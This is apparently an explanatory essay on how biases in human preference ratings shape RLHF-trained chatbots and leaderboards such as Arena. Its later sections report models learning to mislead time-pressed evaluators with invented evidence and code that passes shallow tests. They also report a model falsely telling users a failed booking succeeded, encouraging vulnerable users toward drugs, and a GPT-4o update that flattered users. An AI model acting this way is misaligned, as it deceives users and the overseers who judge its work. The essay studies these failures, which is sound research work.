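The researchers classified each inconsistency partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, so it follows almost directly that they report all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes. A simpler explanation may be that raters scored replies relative to each other. PRISM participants rated up to four replies to the same opening prompt, so someone could give an ordinary greeting 100 when it was the best on the screen and 10 when it was the worst.

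### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

To test whether inconsistency matters for safety judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio, which compares how widely the person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores were no more alike within a theme than across themes. The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, judged prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. The researchers also simulated panels of five people, each of whom called a prompt harmful if they scored it above 50. Removing the raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

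But the ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves on the same question. Someone who scores a mild privacy request at 20 and a serious one at 90 tends to have a higher ratio than someone who scores both at 90, so the filter may have removed discerning raters along with unreliable ones.

The headline figure may also combine the results of two filters. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only low-ratio raters, and 11 changed when they contained only high-ratio raters. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11% and the two counts together are about 19%. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

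### Carelessness, noise and averaging

The inconsistencies might just reflect carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the prompts. But inattention could vary with content too, since a careful rater might think hard about a political question and not care what score "Hi there!" gets. In PluriHarms, traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted who had a high inconsistency ratio, so developers could not easily screen those people out in advance.

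Ghafouri and colleagues object to handling the problem with statistical models that estimate a separate error rate for each rater and each question, because this treats different problems as larger or smaller amounts of the same noise. A developer should discard or discount a rating from someone who has no opinion, but should ask a better question when the rater's opinion depends on the wording.

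Many developers would rely on averaging instead, which cancels out random choices but not a shared bias.

Suppose 100 people compare a long answer, A, with a shorter, more accurate one, B. Forty can judge accuracy, and they choose B 30 to 10. The other 60 have no opinion. If those 60 choose at random and split evenly, B wins 60 to 40. If 70% of them pick A because it is longer, A wins 52 to 48.

### Do people know what they reward?

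People with firm preferences may still be wrong about the reasons for them. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

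Researchers can use PRISM to compare what people say they value in an AI system's answers with what they rate highly. Before their conversations, participants scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with the 29,347 ratings that 1,396 of the participants later gave. Answer length was the feature most strongly linked to ratings, but the survey did not include it.

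The researchers first measured each quality with a text proxy, a feature that software could calculate from the answer, such as the number of phrases that introduce different viewpoints as a proxy for diversity of views. People who gave a quality higher priority did not clearly reward its proxy more. On average, raising a quality's priority by one standard deviation added 0.09 rating points to the reward for its proxy (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

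They then replaced the proxies with other participants' opinions of how well each model did on each quality, and the effect rose to 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when they deliberately mismatched the qualities, for example by comparing the priority someone gave to safety with opinions of a model's creativity. People's stated priorities therefore do relate to what they reward, at least when other people's perceptions define the quality. Part of the increase may be because opinions averaged over many people contain less noise than a count from a single answer.

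The proxies, such as counting numbers and capitalized words to measure factuality, were poor measures of what participants perceived. Longer answers did seem more factual to participants. A person could sincerely value facts and still prefer longer answers because they look well informed.

Participants also rated their reasons for choosing an answer. These closely matched their impressions of the answer, so people who said they chose it for its creativity also tended to rate it as creative. But the reasons were only weakly related to the answer's measured features. Participants gave both the reasons and the impressions after the conversation, so a halo effect or an attempt to justify the choice could also explain the match.

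People's specific requests predicted how much they rewarded length better than their general priorities did. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less, even when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations. In their model, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would reward length by about 6.2 points less than someone who never did, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.56 points. However, few participants made such requests, and the software missed most indirect ones.

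### Predicting what one person will choose

People seem to differ in how much they like long answers. Chen and colleagues estimated an average reward for length of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, in units that adjust for how widely each person spreads their scores. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 9% of people reward shorter answers.

The median participant in PRISM had six conversations, which is too few to tell which people have which preferences. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated their preferences from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. But in simulations where people had stable preferences that differed as much as the researchers estimated, the correlation was almost as low, so the low correlation isn't evidence that people's preferences are unstable.

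A model with no information about the rater correctly predicted which of two answers they would rate higher 65.8% of the time, close to the 66% ceiling that Prolific reports for its HUMAINE votes. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better general model raised it by 1.11 points, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55 points.

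*PRISM-X* tested personalization on 530 participants from the original PRISM study, who returned two years later and talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a version of Llama 3.1 trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another was also trained on the individual participant's ratings. The other two were the original model and one given a written description of the participant. Participants preferred the two trained versions to the other models, but the individual version did only marginally better than the pooled one.

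That small gain doesn't mean everyone wants the same answers. It may be small because a few conversations contain too little information about a person, or because that person's tastes changed in two years. The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models but was much worse at predicting participants' individual judgments than participants were at repeating their own. So people's judgments were consistent in some ways that GPT-4o could not reproduce from their profiles.

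### Tired or distressed raters

A rater's judgment may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to disturbing material, heavy workloads and poor support could shift what raters reward. They predict that distressed raters will favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. Raters who work for the same company under the same conditions might shift together, in which case comparing their ratings with each other would not reveal the shift.

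Suppose distress affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the reassuring answer. The overall effect is

0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points

so an answer that would have won 50% of the time wins 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a score advantage of about 0.12.

Similar raters also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters who produce preference data.

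So far, rater-state bias is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyzed no rater data, and most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Their proposed pilot study would check whether they can reliably measure reassurance in answers from three versions of an open model. It could not show that distressed raters caused any difference between the versions, especially since GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training. Testing the cause would require records of what raters had seen before each judgment, or an experiment in which people rate the same answers under different conditions.

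## What happens when a model is trained on biased ratings?

A rater's slight preference for longer answers does little harm in a single comparison, but training applies it to many thousands of answers, and the effect adds up. In the simplest case, best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating.

Suppose raters give half a point for every point of style:

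rating = quality + 0.5 × style

Quality and style are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If raters cared only about quality, keeping the best of 16 answers would raise it by 1.77 on average, the expected value of the highest of 16 random draws. With the bias, quality rises by 1.58 and style by 0.79. Both figures come from the formula

rise in a feature = 1.77 × (covariance of the feature with the rating) / (standard deviation of the rating)

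The covariance between quality and the rating is 1, and the standard deviation of the rating is √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118, so quality improves by 1.58. This is about a tenth less than it would improve without the bias.

If the standard deviation of style triples, its covariance with the rating becomes 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and the standard deviation of the rating becomes √(1 + 2.25) = 1.80. Quality then rises by only 0.98, while style rises by 4.4. Raters are no more biased than before, since a point of style still adds half a point to the rating, but style now varies more among the responses being selected. The rating rises by 3.18 instead of 1.97, so a developer who watched only the ratings would think the second selection had worked better.

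Features of style are often easy to change and vary widely between answers. A language model can double the length of an answer or add ten headings much more easily than it can halve its errors, so selecting for higher ratings tends to change style more than accuracy.

Quality still improves in both examples. It falls only if style and quality are negatively correlated. In the example where style varies more, quality falls when the correlation is below about −0.67. At −0.8, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers lowers quality by 0.38.

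### From selection to training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a similar rule that doesn't depend on bell curves. Best-of-N selection changes the average amount of any behavior by

N × covariance(behavior, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than the one in question. U^(N−1) is the chance that none of the other candidates scores higher. A behavior therefore becomes more common if it is concentrated among the top-scoring answers, even if answers with that behavior score slightly worse on average.

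RLHF's ideal solution instead reweights the model's answers by exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose agreeable and critical answers are equally good and equally common at first, but raters favor the agreeable one by odds of 1.12 to 1, as in the adjusted HUMAINE votes. If β is 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power:

1.12^10 = 3.1

Agreeable answers now make up 76% of the model's output instead of 50%. If β is 0.05, they make up 91%. Real training only approximates this solution, and answers of the same kind vary in score. But the example shows how a preference too small to notice in 100 comparisons can produce an obvious change in the model's output.

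The effect also depends on the original model, and is small if that model already tends to correct its users. If only 1% of its answers were agreeable, the same training with β at 0.1 would raise that to about 3%.

A majority of votes for agreement is not enough to produce this effect. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are

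0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095

so a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices scores corrections slightly higher on average. A few errors that raters find obvious can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer that the user was "really not sure" about. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

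They then let an ordinary model answer freely and applied best-of-N selection. Choosing from more candidates made sycophantic answers more common on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less common on the others. Optimizing against a single reward model can therefore make a language model more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others, which an average over all questions would hide.

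### Length in early RLHF

Length is the clearest early example of an easily produced feature that training can select for instead of quality. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied RLHF to small Llama models using three kinds of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model deliberately wrote a better and a worse reply.

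| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The win rates compare each trained model with the model before RLHF.

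To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, only about 2% of the reward gain was not due to length. This figure is rough because training had lengthened the answers so much that few bands contained both old and new ones. A run with a stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together, and 15% of its gain was not due to length. Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

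A reward gain due to length could still reflect better answers, since longer answers can be more complete. The researchers therefore replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen target length, regardless of content. Training with this formula worked about as well as ordinary RLHF on all three datasets.

The judges' preferences don't fully explain the result. They were simulated raters built from OpenAI models, which may have favored length, but when the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, its win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty made the difference. Repetition would have moved the model far from its starting point, so adding description was the way to write more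 with the smallest penalty. When the model was trained on length without the penalty, its win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

The preferences in all three datasets leaned only slightly toward longer answers. But on WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, even though the model predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly. As with lists and bold text, the reward model was more biased than the data it learned from.

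### Approval without accuracy

Increasingly convincing mistakes are harder for a developer to notice than longer answers, which are easy to spot, because the mistakes fool the people checking the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to make such mistakes in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation.

In the question-answering task, Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, DeepSeek Coder wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. Each model had about seven billion parameters.

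The researchers trained three models, each with a different reward. For question answering, the general reward came from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the task-specific reward came from one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. No suitable human ratings existed for programming, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

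The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience of reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had used a trial round to remove people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct judgments. For each task, they judged output from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which model had produced it.

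| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. Correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward, according to the figures reproduced in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training. The last row of the table uses only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase in approval there can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

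After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators who read its arguments were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. Their task was already difficult because they had only three minutes, and the average passage had about 5,000 tokens and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. They had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's account of it.

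The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

Wrong answers became more convincing partly because they were more coherent. Before RLHF, an answer might start by supporting one choice and end by supporting the other. After RLHF, answers tended to be consistent, with invented or selective evidence that seemed to fit and reasoning errors that were harder to spot. Incorrect programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators tended to write a few simple tests, which the programs often passed while failing many of the benchmark's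 tests.

The researchers also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and evaluators' tendency to approve wrong outputs grew much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard practice, not a setup designed to produce misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward and found that the trained model picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

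The cause was in the training code, which cut each passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the passage. A model can't learn to answer correctly from text that lacks the answer, and a reward model that can't check answers against the passage can only reward arguments for how convincing they sound.

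Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the text missing from the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore depended on access to the full passage, but the original decline in accuracy also seems to have depended on the older model or the way it answered.

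They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they haven't shown that people would find the corrected model's mistakes easier to catch. They also tested only one of the three rewards. But their results weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF was enough to produce the effect on this task.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The second reason is fair, since their own evaluators had only three minutes, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer the question.

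The programming result is more reliable, though the experiment had flaws. Its code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. But the reward for programming came from two simple tests, not human ratings, so this experiment shows what can happen when checks are shallow, whether by people or by automated tests.

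Neither side doubts that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in commercial products trained on feedback from their users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

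OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

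The selection example shows how this could happen. When style varies three times as much as quality, doubling style's weight in the rating from 0.5 to 1 reduces the gain in quality from 0.98 to 0.56. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, so nobody outside the company can make the same calculation for GPT-4o.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable test results more weight than the testers' impressions,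 which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model to earn more of the same kind of approval. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic advice higher, so a more sycophantic model would probably do well in such a test. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval.

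By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first post, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to give users more control over the model's personality.

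The episode is strong evidence that a model can become much more sycophantic while its approval ratings look good. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and released no measurements of what each change contributed.

### Training on users' reactions

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied thumbs-up training in isolation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the feedback, then repeated the process with the new version. Llama 3 had already had safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well.

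The researchers created four kinds of conversation, and the model learned to behave badly in all of them.

| Conversation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Supporting a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
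| Advice on trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. In the booking example, any user might give a thumbs up to the message confirming the booking, because users rate the conversation when it ends and only discover the failure later.

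Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tested a mixed population. When only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. Averaging feedback over all users does not prevent this, because the model can earn the highest reward from both groups by treating them differently. The behavior is also hard to find, since a developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

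The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and using language models to filter out bad conversations. Both helped only partly, and the filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These results show what can happen when a model is trained on certain feedback, but not how often real users give such feedback. The feedback was simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that one of the four setups was unrealistic. The model could also recognize vulnerable users fairly easily, because their background information suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. A chatbot rarely gets such a description of a real user, although one that remembers past conversations may have similar clues.

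Paid raters who judge other people's conversations are less exposed to some of these problems. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception tends to favor an answer that repeats it. They have not tested this directly.

### Are newer models more sycophantic or verbose?

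Cheng and colleagues' tests of 11 models showed that sycophancy persisted after GPT-4o's rollback. But comparing old and new chatbots can't isolate the effect of biased ratings, because developers have also changed their data, added checkable rewards and trained models specifically against sycophancy. Comparing the same model before and after preference training is more informative.

Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against a recent open reward model and found that Llama's accuracy on factual questions and its stated confidence stayed at about their original levels. However, Meta had already trained Llama on preference data, so it may have had some biases from the start.

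Lamparth and colleagues penalized long answers. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had worked.

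Something similar happens in the selection example when there are two biases. Suppose raters give half a point for each point of length and of assertiveness, and both vary three times as much as quality. Keeping the best of 16 answers raises length and assertiveness by 3.4 each. If the developer removes length from the rating, assertiveness rises by 4.4 instead of 3.4. The gain in quality also increases, from 0.75 to 0.98, because the two biases are unrelated to quality and to each other. In a real model, cutting words can also remove hedges and useful reasoning.

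A model that becomes less verbose in training could still become more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, perhaps because explaining why someone was wrong takes more words. The length penalty did not measurably change sycophancy in their training experiment.

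## What do leaderboards built on public votes measure?

A chatbot's score on Arena shows how often the site's visitors prefer its answers to other chatbots' answers, on prompts the visitors choose. Arena began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. By 2026 it was a company that reported more than 10 million monthly users, an annualized run rate of $100 million and 82 million votes, up from the 240,000 votes that Chiang and colleagues counted in 2024. AI companies use the rankings to market their models, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, so they have a strong reason to care about moving up or down a few places.

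### Who votes, and on what?

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. After a redesign in late May, 37% of prompts counted as hard, 26% involved coding, 12% were creative writing and 7% were mathematics, with some prompts in more than one category. Slightly more than half were in English.

The redesign also let visitors continue a conversation after voting. The site picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds, and one conversation reached 118 votes. Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds, but the drop was smaller when the earlier answers had also come from Gemini models. A model's score therefore depends partly on whose answers it continues.

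In 2026, Arena started turning some one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons tended to favor the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if models from the same organization had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its ranking formula.

LMArena also discards some votes before calculating scores with the Bradley–Terry model. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a limit on very common prompts removes about 10% of votes, and another filter removes conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025, LMArena has also dropped votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters catch spam and some careless votes, but they don't screen out sincere votes for longer answers.

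### Style control

In August 2024 the site's developers asked why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), named after the group that then ran the site, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = (score of A − score of B) + b × (standardized style difference)

For length, the style difference is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. It is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescaled these values to make differences in length and formatting comparable.

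Suppose visitors choose A's answers over B's 60% of the time, which makes the log-odds 0.405. If A's answers are one unit longer and b is 0.25, the controlled difference between the models is

0.405 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.155

so A would be expected to win 54% of the time if the answers were equally long. On the rating scale, its lead shrinks from about 70 points to 27.

The regression can separate length from ability because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the estimate of b goes up.

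The value in the example is close to the real one. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When it left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for length, or for something else that long answers provide.

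The table shows how controlling for style changed the overall ranks of five models.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls its overall rank did not change, and on hard prompts it moved only from fourth to third.

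Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length has a much larger coefficient. The size of a correction depends on both the coefficient and how far a model's style differs from its rivals', and Opus presumably used much less formatting than they did.

By August 2025, Arena used style control by default when ranking models for ordinary chat. That month it chose to leave style control out of its ranking of models with web search, because style affected those votes differently.

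### Does style control remove too much?

Useful detail makes an answer longer, so controlling for length can remove credit a model deserves. Suppose half of the 0.25 in the worked example comes from voters' taste for long answers and half from steps the reader needed. A fair correction would subtract only 0.125, and A would win 57% of the time instead of 54%. The regression can't separate the two because it doesn't include a measure of usefulness.

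LMSYS acknowledged the problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

A single coefficient for length also applies the same correction to every question, so it will lower the score too much for a model that gives complete instructions for changing a tire and too little for one that pads its answer about the capital of Australia.

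Short answers get the opposite adjustment. If A's answers are one unit shorter than B's and each model wins half the time, the formula predicts that A would win 56% of the time at equal length. That prediction is reasonable if A left out something it could have added, but not if its answers were already complete.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies the same idea to an automatic benchmark, in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled win rate is the rate the regression predicts when the length difference is zero, like the 54% in the worked example. The regression divides the length gap by the typical gap, rather than by the two answers' combined length, and then flattens extreme values. A 20-token gap therefore counts the same whether the answers are short or long, but an answer that is already far longer gains little more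 from extra words. The objection about useful detail applies to this method too.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In spring 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in the Arena. It differed from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had released for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules.

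The experimental model's score may have accurately measured what voters liked, but people could easily mistake it for the score of the model they could download.

Later that month, Arena tested whether emotional tone also affected rankings. It had Gemini 2.0 Flash label each chatbot's tone, then added tone and the number of emojis to the style-control regression. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

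The preference for cheerful answers is not necessarily a bias, since a cheerful answer may suit a cheerful request. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, and Arena suspects this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Removing all credit for tone would penalize models for answering in the tone a visitor wanted.

### Testing in private

Three weeks after the Maverick dispute, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), a group from Cohere, Stanford and elsewhere, raised a broader objection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined about two million comparisons involving 243 models and argued that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately, publish the best result and retract the others. In the most extreme case they describe, one developer tested 27 versions privately before a release.

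Testing many versions of a model and keeping only the best score can raise the model's ranking even if all the versions are equally good. If each version gets 2,000 votes in evenly matched contests, its score has a standard error of about 8 points. The highest of 27 such scores will be about 16 points (two standard errors) too high on average. With that error, a model that should win half its contests looks as if it would win 52%.

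New votes reduce this error. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed the feedback and planned some improvements, but also said that the paper contained incorrect claims and that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 more votes.

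How quickly the bias fades depends on how many new votes arrive and whether the old ones still count. If a model keeps its original 2,000 votes and gains 2,000 new ones, half of the 16-point error remains. After 18,000 new votes, the error is less than 2 points. Discarding the original votes would remove it immediately.

If the versions really differ, new votes do not remove the effect of selecting the highest-scoring one. If voters like the tone of one of the 27 versions, it will keep winning after release. Picking that version is best-of-N selection with the public as the raters, and it favors any style that voters reward, whether or not the answers are more accurate. The resulting score correctly measures voters' preference, but a developer who tests more versions has more chances to find what voters like.

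Arena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this missed the point, because a company that can enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw those that score poorly has an incentive to game the ranking. The public also never learns how the withdrawn models did. According to The Decoder, Arena disputed that testing several versions automatically gives a developer an advantage. Arena is right if the developer ignores the results, but a developer who picks the highest-scoring version does gain an advantage.

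The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions of a model anonymously and withdraw them. Arena now marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release. A developer that offers early public access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which addresses the confusion over Maverick. Arena also gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models, so the tests can supply training data as well as a score.

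### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM Research, found that deleting two votes from one set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The Decoder reports that one version of GPT-4 replaced another.

Both deleted votes recorded surprising losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The Decoder attributes these losses to the version that started in first place, but deleting a model's losses raises its score, so they more likely belonged to the version that overtook it.

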